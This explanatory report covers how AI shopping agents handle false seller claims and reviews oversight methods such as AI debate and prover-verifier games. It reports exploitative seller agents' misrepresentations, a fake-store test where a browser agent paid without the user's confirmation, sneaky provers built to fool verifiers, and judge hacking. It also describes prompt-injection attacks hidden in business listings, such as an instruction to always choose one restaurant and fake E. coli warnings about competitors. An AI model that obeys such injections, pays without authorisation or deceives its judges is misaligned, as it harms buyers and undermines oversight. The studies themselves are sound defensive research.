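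Across all the runs, buyers completed 1,456 deals involving an unavailable or overstated item, and they inspected first in every deal where they could, which was 1,422 of them, or 98%. In the other 34, the seller was shipping the item, and the marketplace offered no way to inspect shipped goods.

The inspections almost never helped, because the tool returned a quality score that the simulator had stored with the listing instead of examining the item. If the listing matched something in the seller's inventory, the score came from that item. If nothing matched, the simulator picked a random score from the range the seller had claimed. A buyer who inspected a nonexistent "like new" vacuum cleaner could therefore get a score that fit "like new". In 1,407 of the 1,422 deals, the score agreed with the seller's description.

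The buyers correctly read the inspection result as their instructions described it, as the condition recorded by the platform. But the result often depended on what the seller had claimed, so the inspection didn't really check the claim. A real marketplace would have the same weakness if its record of a car's history came from a form the seller filled in.

Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of truthful inspections by recalculating the results as if every inspection had revealed the problem and every buyer had then refused the item. In the original results, orders to exploit others raised a tested agent's average weekly earnings from $20 under ordinary instructions to $33. In the recalculation, they raised earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18. The recalculation kept the agents' behaviour fixed, so it leaves out any new tricks that sellers might try once inspections worked.

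Buyers handled claims about reputation better. In the three original markets, sellers and buyers made 282 claims about ratings or past sales that the platform's records did not support, and there was no sign that another agent acted on any of them.

### Seeing the problem and buying anyway

In the runs with exploitative sellers, only 38 deals had an inspection score below the condition the seller had stated. Buyers cancelled 31 of these and completed six. Some of the six may not have been errors, since a buyer might sensibly accept a worn phone at a low enough price. The numbers are small, but they suggest that these agents usually cancel when an inspection shows that the seller overstated the condition.

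In *Used Car Salesbots?*, untrained buyers facing a seller trained for profit often paid more than their own limit, although that limit was in their instructions and no seller could falsify it. Models in Visa's shopping benchmark made a similar error by buying something when nothing on offer suited the consumer. A buyer's agent might avoid many such purchases if ordinary software, rather than the model, compared the final price with the consumer's limit and blocked any payment above it. A price limit is easy to enforce this way, but it is much harder to write a rule for how much a scratched screen should matter.

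### Fake awards and hidden instructions

Sometimes a buyer's agent has nowhere to check a seller's claims. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' agents ordered from Mexican restaurants or hired contractors. The agents could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay, but they had no independent source to confirm what a business wrote about itself.

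The researchers tested five manipulative versions of a business's description. One listed fake honours, including a place in the Michelin restaurant guide. Another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The last two contained hidden commands to the customers' agents, a trick known as *prompt injection*. The milder injection told agents always to choose this restaurant. The stronger one declared an emergency, claiming that one competitor had an E. coli outbreak and others were under investigation for fraud, and told agents not to contact those competitors.

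The manipulation had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of it, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. When exposed to injections, they often sent all their payments to the manipulating business, and the two small models also paid it more when it displayed fake honours or invented reviews. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not have the same weaknesses. The gap between strong and weak models matters more than any particular weakness, because a cheap shopping service may run on a weak model.

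The models that resisted the false claims did so by giving them less weight, since they could not check them. A model should always ignore a hidden command, but it should ignore an award only if fake awards are common. All the added claims in this experiment were false, so the results don't show whether these models would also have overlooked a restaurant that had earned its award.

An agent may also discount a claim according to who makes it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that shopping agents penalised products with a "sponsored" tag and favoured products that the platform endorsed. This is roughly the right response under the theory of cheap talk, because a seller pays for a sponsored place whether or not the product is good. Favouring endorsed products is safe only while sellers can't imitate or buy the platform's endorsement. The agents also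 strongly preferred products in certain positions on the page, although position has nothing to do with quality.

### Taking the first offer

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick in Magentic Marketplace, but in some conditions it always accepted the first offer it received. The other models chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues calculate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, but an agent can't check that without seeing the others.

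Most models also contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Longer lists made their choices worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote to every business on the list but did not choose better as a result.

This weakness makes false claims harder to catch, because comparing offers is one way to expose them. If three dealers describe the same model of car and only one says it never needs a new timing belt, the buyer's agent has a reason to investigate. An agent that stops at the first offer never sees the disagreement. Sellers also learn from this behaviour, and a business whose customers always take the first offer will spend its money on faster replies instead of better products.

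Agents also seem to miss more when product details are harder to inspect. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a simulated shop in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models. The models were less likely to find the lowest price per unit when their instructions were vague and inspecting a product's details carried an artificial cost. The shop hadn't lied to them, and any agent could find the better price by opening the right page. Real consumers usually give vague instructions, though, and each page an agent opens takes some of its operator's time and computing power.

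Some buyers in BazaarBench also confirmed purchases too early, either before an arranged meeting without having inspected the item or before a shipment was due. This happened in 321 completed deals in the market run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 88 in the GPT-5.5 market and 49 in the GPT-5.4-mini market. Few of these buyers were harmed. In the DeepSeek market, only 11 deals completed without an inspection involved an unavailable or overstated item. An operator that judged its agent by complaints would have thought the agent was doing well, although the agent was relying on sellers who mostly happened to be honest.

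### Fake deals and fake stores

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine AI models on 6,156 Christmas shopping attempts. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of cases, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of attempts, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time.

This is a much worse result than the strongest models achieved against the fake awards in Magentic Marketplace, despite another year of progress. Fake deals may mislead agents more effectively than fake awards because shoppers ask their agents to find low prices, and a fake deal appears to offer one. The AI consumers that kept returning to cheap but dishonest experts made a similar mistake. Claude Opus's perfect record is impressive only if it also bought genuine deals.

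Checking the product description doesn't help when the whole store is fake. CyberInsider reports that Guardio Labs, a security company, used an AI website builder to make a convincing copy of Walmart's online store. The company then told Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, to buy an Apple Watch. In at least some attempts, Comet found the fake listing, put the watch in the cart and filled in the payment details without asking the user to confirm.

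The description of the watch might have been accurate, since a scammer can copy it from the real product page. The false claim was that the store belonged to Walmart. Comet could have checked that by comparing the site's address with Walmart's, which is easier than judging most claims about quality. CBS News also reported in November 2026 that AI bots were accidentally steering shoppers to fake stores. A buyer's agent therefore needs to verify the seller's identity before it checks any other claims.

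### Would a warning help?

The easiest remedy would be to tell the buyer's agent that sellers may lie. KnownLieBench gives some idea of the possible effect, because a customer with low initial trust behaves much as a warned one might. That customer caught 72% of the lies that agents told for a business goal, while the trusting customer caught 32%. But it could look up the real policy whenever it chose to, so it could check the claims it doubted.

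General caution helped far less in BazaarBench. The ordinary instructions already told buyers to ask for photos when an item's condition was unclear and to walk away from unsupported listings. Buyers inspected nearly every bad item but still bought it, because the inspection tool gave them no reason not to. A stronger warning could not have helped them identify the false listings, and it might have made them refuse honest sellers too, like the AI consumers that stayed out of the market entirely.

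A warning about a particular listing is more useful, and the platform in BazaarBench could have given one. During the week-long runs, its software compared listings with sellers' inventories and recorded 2,319 warnings of mismatches. Wang and colleagues did not show these warnings to the buyers, who completed 843 of the 881 affected deals. Buyers who saw a poor inspection score cancelled about four deals in five, so buyers would probably have cancelled many of the 843 if they had seen the warnings.

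## Does it help if another agent argues against the seller?

Nobody in those markets had the job of finding fault with a listing. A buyer agent that questions a seller agent hears only one side. AI researchers call this a *consultancy*, in which one agent argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person who questions a single chatbot about its answer is also in a consultancy.

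In a consultancy, where only the seller agent argues, the buyer agent often doesn't know which claims to check. Suppose the seller agent supplies a car's history with 200 entries, one of them false, and the buyer agent has time to check ten. If it picks the ten at random, it has a 5% chance of finding the false entry. If it checks the ten that the seller agent suggests, it has almost no chance. A second agent that knew which entry was false, and wanted to expose it, could point it out to the buyer agent, which would then need to check only that entry.

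### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI agents debate each other so that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Both agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins and which loses.

In the car sale, the judge might have to decide whether the car has ever been in a crash. The seller agent says it hasn't and cites the full service history. The opposing agent replies that the history shows a new front wing and a new headlamp in the same week. The seller agent says that the owner scraped a gatepost. The opposing agent then produces the garage's invoice, which includes four hours spent straightening the chassis. The exchange has narrowed a question about the car's whole history to one line of an invoice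 that the judge can read.

The two agents never mentioned the tyres, the mileage or most of the service history. Irving and colleagues see this narrowness as a strength. The full case for and against a claim includes every point and every possible reply, which is far too much for the judge to read. But if both agents choose their best reply at each turn, their single exchange is evidence about the full case. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a position in the board game Go can watch two experts play it out and count the score.

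The method depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test, and ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole digit, and one argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only six in total. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels.

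For that result, the lying agent had to name its false digit at the start. When it could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4%. A buyer agent should therefore save the seller's exact claim before anyone disputes it, so that the seller can't change "accident-free" to "no structural damage" halfway through the argument.

### Settling a large dispute with one check

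Suppose the seller agent says that a car's repairs have cost £3,000 in total, over 64 invoices, and a critic says the true figure is higher. To avoid reading all 64 invoices, the judge asks the seller agent for two subtotals, each covering 32 of them. The seller agent gives £1,400 and £1,600. If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false, because two true subtotals would add up to the true total. The critic points to a false subtotal, and the seller agent has to split it in two. After six splits, the dispute is about a single invoice, which the judge reads.

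An honest seller agent is safe under this procedure because all its subtotals are correct. Whichever ones the critic disputes, the last invoice will match what the seller agent said. The work also grows very slowly with the number of invoices, and a million would need only 20 splits. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many prime numbers there are below a very large limit, with a judge that does some addition and then tests whether one number is prime.

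How little can a judge get away with reading? Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no digits) that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. In their main method, *cross-examination*, one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other names a step that is wrong. The judge reads which step that is, the result that the first side gave for it and the two values that went into it. For a calculation of *s* simple steps, the judge needs at most

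log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

For a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed step and three to check it. No procedure can do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit record, the judge has to read at least about 20 bits.

An opponent is particularly useful against a claim like "accident-free". One document can prove that a car has been in a crash, but no single document can prove that it never has, because none covers every day of the car's life. Irving and colleagues express the difference in symbols. With only one advocate, the judge *H* can settle a question *q* if

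∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

meaning that there is some evidence *x* that the judge can check and accept. With an opponent, the condition becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

meaning that there is some *x* that the judge still accepts after every possible reply *y*. "Accident-free" has this second form, because it is true only if no record anywhere shows a crash.

Each further turn adds another layer to the formula. A quick judge with one advocate can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, a class called NP. If there are two debaters who play perfectly, and the number of turns can grow with the problem, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

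### What the proofs assume

Debaters must be able to show the judge evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. If nobody recorded a car's crash, or neither agent can get the record, their arguments give the buyer no reason to revise the 80% chance that the car is sound. Debate therefore helps more with the capability gap than with the information gap. It narrows the information gap only when the opposing agent can produce a fact that the seller agent left out.

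The evidence must also be genuine. A critic that relied on BazaarBench's faulty inspection tool would have endorsed the same false listings as the buyers did.

The proofs also assume very able debaters. The critic has to know the true subtotal to point out a false one, so somebody still has to read all the invoices, even though the judge doesn't. The 2018 proof allowed the honest debater an exponential number of steps, which soon becomes more than any computer could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives procedures in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, which is far more manageable, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. A buyer's critic would then not need to match the computing power of a large retailer's agent. But the 2026 results on how little the judge must read again assume debaters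 with unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether debates between real language models would need as little reading.

Many disputes about cars also depend on several pieces of weak evidence rather than one decisive document. The evidence of a crash might be a slight mismatch in the paint, uneven gaps between panels and a missing invoice, none of which proves much alone. An agent shouldn't win the argument by explaining away just one of them. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it has overstated it. They add that such debates need testing, because people find this kind of evidence hard to judge.

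### A rival seller or a hired critic

In the original proposal, each agent chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. A seller agent can't choose its side, so someone else has to argue against it, such as a rival seller or a critic that the buyer hires.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) consider a decision maker who learns from people with a stake in the outcome, who can hide facts but not falsify them. If the decision maker is well informed and suitably suspicious of silence, competition between those people may be unnecessary, because the decision maker will infer that even a single seller who stays silent is hiding something unfavorable. Competition alone is generally not enough to protect a naive decision maker, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because then someone gains from revealing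 each fact that another would like to hide.

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, analyse persuaders whose interests are exactly opposed and who can each run their own tests. They show that for a question with two possible answers, such as whether a car has been in a crash, the decision maker always learns the truth if at least one persuader cares what the decision maker learns.

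A rival dealer fits this description only partly. It wants the buyer to leave the first dealer, so it has a motive to mention the crash, but it may not have access to the records of a car it doesn't own. It will also keep quiet about a fault that its own cars share, such as a weak gearbox in that model, and the two dealers might agree not to criticise each other. Gentzkow and Kamenica identify a condition under which adding persuaders never reduces what the decision maker learns. Roughly, each persuader must be able to add any further information without the others' help, which a rival can't do if it can't get the car's records.

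A rival can also lie, as some restaurants in Magentic Marketplace did about their competitors. A buyer agent should therefore use a rival's accusation to decide what to check, and give the accusation little weight if it can't be checked.

A hired critic can investigate the particular car that the buyer wants. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why it may be better to give such a critic a one-sided job. Suppose the buyer asks one agent to look for reasons for and against buying the car, and can reward it only according to the buyer's decision. Strong evidence on both sides cancels out, leaving the buyer as undecided as if the agent had found nothing. So once the agent has found something on one side, it has no reason to look at the other. If instead one agent is rewarded when the buyer buys and another when the buyer walks away, both have a reason to keep looking, and the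 seller already pays for the first.

*Partisan Advocates* extends this work and concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) is less encouraging for decision makers who cannot promise payments that depend on the outcome. In its model, an expert may search less because another expert is also searching, and the decision maker can even be better off with one biased expert than with two who have opposite biases. Unlike a buyer who hires a critic, one who just hopes that a rival dealer will speak up cannot offer outcome-based payments.

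Whether the critic has searched matters most when it reports no problem. Suppose that 20 of every 100 cars are damaged, as before, and that a diligent critic finds the crash record for 15 of them. If it reports no problem, the car is one of the remaining 85, of which 80 are sound. The chance that the car is sound rises from 80% to 94%, and its average worth to the buyer rises from £9,000 to about £9,706. If the critic never searched, its report is no evidence that the car is sound, and a buyer who pays extra because of it is making a mistake.

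A critic that earns more when the buyer doesn't buy may object to sound cars too. This does little harm if the buyer agent acts only on objections it can confirm, for example by matching a crash record to the car's registration number, but much more if it simply trusts the critic.

### What AI judges do with a critic

In early experiments, debate helped mainly when the judge lacked the source text. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. The judges did better with a debate than with a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found similar gains with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The advantage shrank when judges could read the passage. Zachary Kenton and colleagues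 (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also tested mathematics, coding and logic. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

A car buyer resembles the judge in those experiments, who hadn't read the passage. But both debaters had read it, and in a sale the seller may be the only one with the car's full history, so the results may not carry over.

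*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic can help when the judge already sees everything. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debates, a critic running on the same model could either agree or disagree with the solution and explained why, so neither side had to argue for something it considered false. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

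Elasky and colleagues scored judges with *macro-F1*, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Points gained from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
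|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. In both of those pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less often after hearing from a critic, and tended to summarise its objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge and the judge verifies what the critic says. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show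 whether meeting only one would have helped a little. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

Where debate did help, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. In a car market, that would mean fewer crashed cars sold as sound, with about as many honest sellers turned away as before. A service that offers a critic could first test it on cars whose histories the service knows, to see whether the critic spots more crashes than the buyer agent does alone.

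Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they read what the two sides said after their opening statements. A buyer agent might therefore need only one independent critique of a listing, which takes less computation than a long argument. But the judges in this experiment could already see the whole problem, so replies could not add new facts. A seller's reply might add facts the buyer needs, for example by showing that a crash record the critic found belongs to a car with a similar registration number.

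The successful judges scored within three points of the critic, so their checking did not make them much more accurate than the critic. Checking would matter more if the critic had a motive to mislead, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

### Can a debate change a judge's mind?

A judge may start with a false belief, like a consumer who is sure that a certain make of car never has problems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied whether debate can correct such beliefs. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For example, a judge who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed might have to choose between two statements about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements, taking three turns of up to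 100 words for each. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debates. In the consultancies, where the AI argued for just one of the two statements, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. So an opponent helped people, but not very much. Guessing would have been right half the time, and people who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, so their judgment would be a poor basis for spending £8,500.

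People who were more confident were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate judges with others who had read debates before a group discussion. After the debate, 61.3% of them chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A buyer agent that shows its owner both sides of a dispute might therefore ask how sure the owner is, and look for more evidence if the owner is unsure.

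The results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance, and three other commercial models showed no clear change. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and one, Gemma-3-4B, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the commercial models already knew most of the answers, while the people started out below 50%. A debate therefore had more chances to mislead the models than to correct them. Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic, which brought their starting accuracy down to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but still made no significant difference to the other three. When Claude Sonnet 4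 was told to believe something false, its accuracy went from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, but right about some models. A buyer agent whose owner has told it that a make is reliable may keep believing so after a critic has shown otherwise.

Adding more judges helped people but mostly failed to help AI models. The accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote among human judges rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Expanding panels of AI judges from three members to seven made no significant difference. When all the members were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion could hurt accuracy. In panels of three, an outnumbered judge who had been told the truth abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while an outnumbered judge who had been told a falsehood switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different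 models showed the reverse pattern, so a buyer who wants a second opinion is better off asking a different model.

### Misleading a judge with true statements

A critic can refute a lie, but a seller agent can also mislead by choosing which true things to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It can do this truthfully while favouring evidence that suggests the owners neglected maintenance. The judge then correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but also comes to blame the owners, although nobody debated who was at fault. Similarly, a seller agent could win a debate about whether a car has crashed by showing photographs of a spotless engine bay and receipts from an expensive garage. The buyer correctly concludes that the car has never crashed, but also comes to believe that the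 engine is in excellent condition.

Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical version of this problem in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. Suppose the first debater shifts every report in the same direction by an amount Δ. If Δ is small enough, no single report justifies a challenge, and the debater wins about as often as an honest one would. Over *T* rounds, the information it slips to the judge about the undebated matter grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until there is nothing left to convey. Longer debates therefore give more room for this influence, and a debater that halves its shift can make up for it with four times as many rounds.

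Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average of the last *N* reports. Honest errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out, but a constant bias remains in the average. The smallest bias the opponent can expose therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so with 100 reports it is about a tenth as large as with one. For example, if a seller agent overstates the remaining life of a car's tyres, brakes, clutch and battery by 5% each, no single estimate may be worth disputing, but a critic that considers all four can point out that every error favours the seller.

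The remedy makes more work for the judge, who has to examine all the reports in the average. It is also aimed at consistent bias in numerical estimates, and would not stop a seller agent from choosing flattering photographs. To guard against that, a buyer agent can at least list what the debate settled and keep treating the engine as unchecked.

### Agreeing instead of arguing

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried replacing the contest with a joint search for the truth. They used difficult exam questions that two capable models had answered differently, one correctly and one incorrectly. The models looked for the *crux*, the premise or step they disagreed on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

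| What the weak judge had to go on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 19.6% |
| A debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| A joint search for the crux | 62.1% |

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, debate did worse than two separate arguments. On Elasky and colleagues' programming problems, debate still did better after a second consultant was added. One likely reason for the difference is that Jiang and colleagues made each debater defend its first answer to the end, while Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree. Jiang and colleagues' judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, may also have been too weak to check what the debaters said. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with one pair of models, debate did slightly better than the joint search.

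The judge had almost no effect on the outcome of the joint search. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. The accepted answers included wrong ones, in cases Jiang and colleagues call *agreement traps*. The stronger model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a judge that knew which model was stronger could have used its answer without any discussion.

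Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. A buyer shouldn't assume that of a seller agent, which has an incentive to hold its position until the critic concedes. The method suits two agents that both work for the buyer. If one thinks a crash record belongs to this car and the other thinks it belongs to a similar one, they can compare the registration numbers and find the character that one of them misread.

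### Playing to the judge

Debaters can also win by exploiting a judge's weaknesses, which researchers call *judge hacking*. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues worried that no reply would persuade a judge who wanted a debater's opening lie to be true. Zhang and colleagues note that AI judges favour some answers because of the answers' position or length, or because the judges wrote them. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. A merchant could train a seller agent in the same way against whichever model most buyers use.

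Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that would make many of these tricks useless. The judge accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks, and gives no credit for arguments or explanations. A long and flattering answer then helps the seller only if it leads to a check that the claim passes. The seller agent might still steer the buyer towards checks that the car is sure to pass, such as the mileage and the number of owners. To prevent that, the judge chooses some of its checks at random, with a probability that it sets before the seller agent speaks. This protection works only if the judge can list checks that would expose the lie, which it can't do for a crash that left no record.

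## Can a weaker agent be trained to check a stronger one?

A buyer agent needs rules for which checks to make and which results to accept. A programmer can write these rules, or the agent can learn them by practising against agents that try to fool it. A *prover-verifier game* is one way to set up this practice. The *prover* tries to convince the *verifier*, which is usually weaker, that a claim is true, and the verifier decides whether to accept it. In a sale, the seller agent is the prover and the buyer agent is the verifier.

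### What the verifier has to learn

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed the game for neural networks. The prover always argues that the answer is "yes", like a dealer who calls every car accident-free, while the verifier is rewarded for being right. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and misleads it when the correct answer is "no".

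*Completeness* means that some prover can get the verifier to accept every true claim. *Soundness* means that no prover can get it to accept a false one. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if claim *x* is true and 0 if it is false, let *p*(*x*) be the evidence that prover *p* offers, and let *v* be 1 if the verifier accepts. In symbols:

∃*p* ∀*x*: *f*(*x*) = 1 ⟹ *v*(*x*, *p*(*x*)) = 1 (completeness)

∀*p* ∀*x*: *v*(*x*, *p*(*x*)) = 1 ⟹ *f*(*x*) = 1 (soundness)

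A buyer agent that rejects everything is sound but not complete.

Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small pictures that each contained a red or blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of a picture, and the prover told it where to look. The verifier learned to look there and to accept a claim only if it found a plus of the right colour. The researchers then stopped training the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it, but the verifier still rejected all or nearly all of the false claims. Another verifier, which had trained with a prover that always helped and so had never needed to check anything, rejected none of them.

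### Why the verifier should commit first

The order in which the two sides choose their strategies matters a great deal. Suppose a buyer agent starts by announcing that it will pay the full price for an "accident-free" car only if an insurer's record confirms the claim. This commitment gives the owner of a sound car a reason to supply evidence instead of only trying to persuade the buyer agent, while the owner of a crashed car has no such record to supply.

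Suppose the seller agent first commits to a way of describing cars, and the buyer agent then decides how much to believe. At £8,500, the buyer in the earlier example should buy any car with at least a 70% chance of being sound. If the descriptions are uninformative, that chance stays at 80% and every car sells. If they reveal which cars have crashed, a fifth of the cars don't sell. The seller agent therefore does best by being uninformative. The prover in Anil and colleagues' game has a similar incentive when it moves first, and they call the result "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much misinformation that nobody knows what is true.

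Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game is sound and complete if the verifier commits to its rule before the prover chooses and before seeing the claim. If both sides choose at once, a sound and complete arrangement is stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends nothing useful. If the verifier sees the claim first, it could pick a rule such as "always accept" that happens to be right for that claim, without learning how to check claims.

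### Practising against an honest and a deceptive prover

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried the game at OpenAI on school mathematics, using models from the GPT-4 family. One prover had to write convincing solutions in two roles, correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

The verifier gives each solution a score *v* between 0 and 1. Let *c* be 1 if a solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *h*(*x*) and *s*(*x*) be the helpful and sneaky solutions to problem *x*. The verifier tries to minimise its average penalty,

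½ E[*ℓ*(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*)] + ½ E[*ℓ*(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), *c*)],

where the penalty *ℓ* is zero only if the score equals *c*. The prover's reward *r*(*v*, *q*) depends on the score and on whether the solution fits the role (*q* = 1) or not (*q* = 0):

*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for any two scores, and *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) if *v*₁ > *v*₂.

So the prover's first priority is to do its assigned job, and its second is to be convincing. Kirchner and colleagues assume that the provers can use any fixed way of turning problems into solutions and that the helpful prover is always right. They prove that, under these assumptions, the equilibria in which the verifier commits first are exactly the cases where soundness and completeness hold. Real language models don't satisfy these assumptions, so the experiments could only approximate the theory.

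In each training round, the verifier first learned from problems with known answers, using solutions written by provers from all earlier rounds. The prover then learned to get high scores from the new verifier. Training went badly when the researchers used a reward with the priorities above. They suspect that the two roles developed recognisable styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A reward that put convincingness first worked better. A buyer agent could easily develop a similar problem if it learned that dishonest listings tend to have bad grammar.

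The game made solutions easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. A model trained only to get right answers began to solve each problem in several ways at once and eventually wrote almost unintelligibly, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. After the game, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions just as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. But the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, according to a pilot study that the researchers warn may be flawed. Late in training, a typical mistake was one wrong equation in an otherwise sound solution.

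The verifier could be far smaller than the prover. Training worked when the verifier had initially been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used for the prover, but training was unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they tuned these cases badly, but the result is still a reason for a buyer to hesitate before using the same model as the seller.

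### Separating the answer from the explanation

This training made the model somewhat less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the model solved about 60% of the problems after the game, compared with 80% after training only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee try to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. They train a *solver* only to be right. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's work in a form that the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which knows the right answer, writes convincing arguments for wrong ones.

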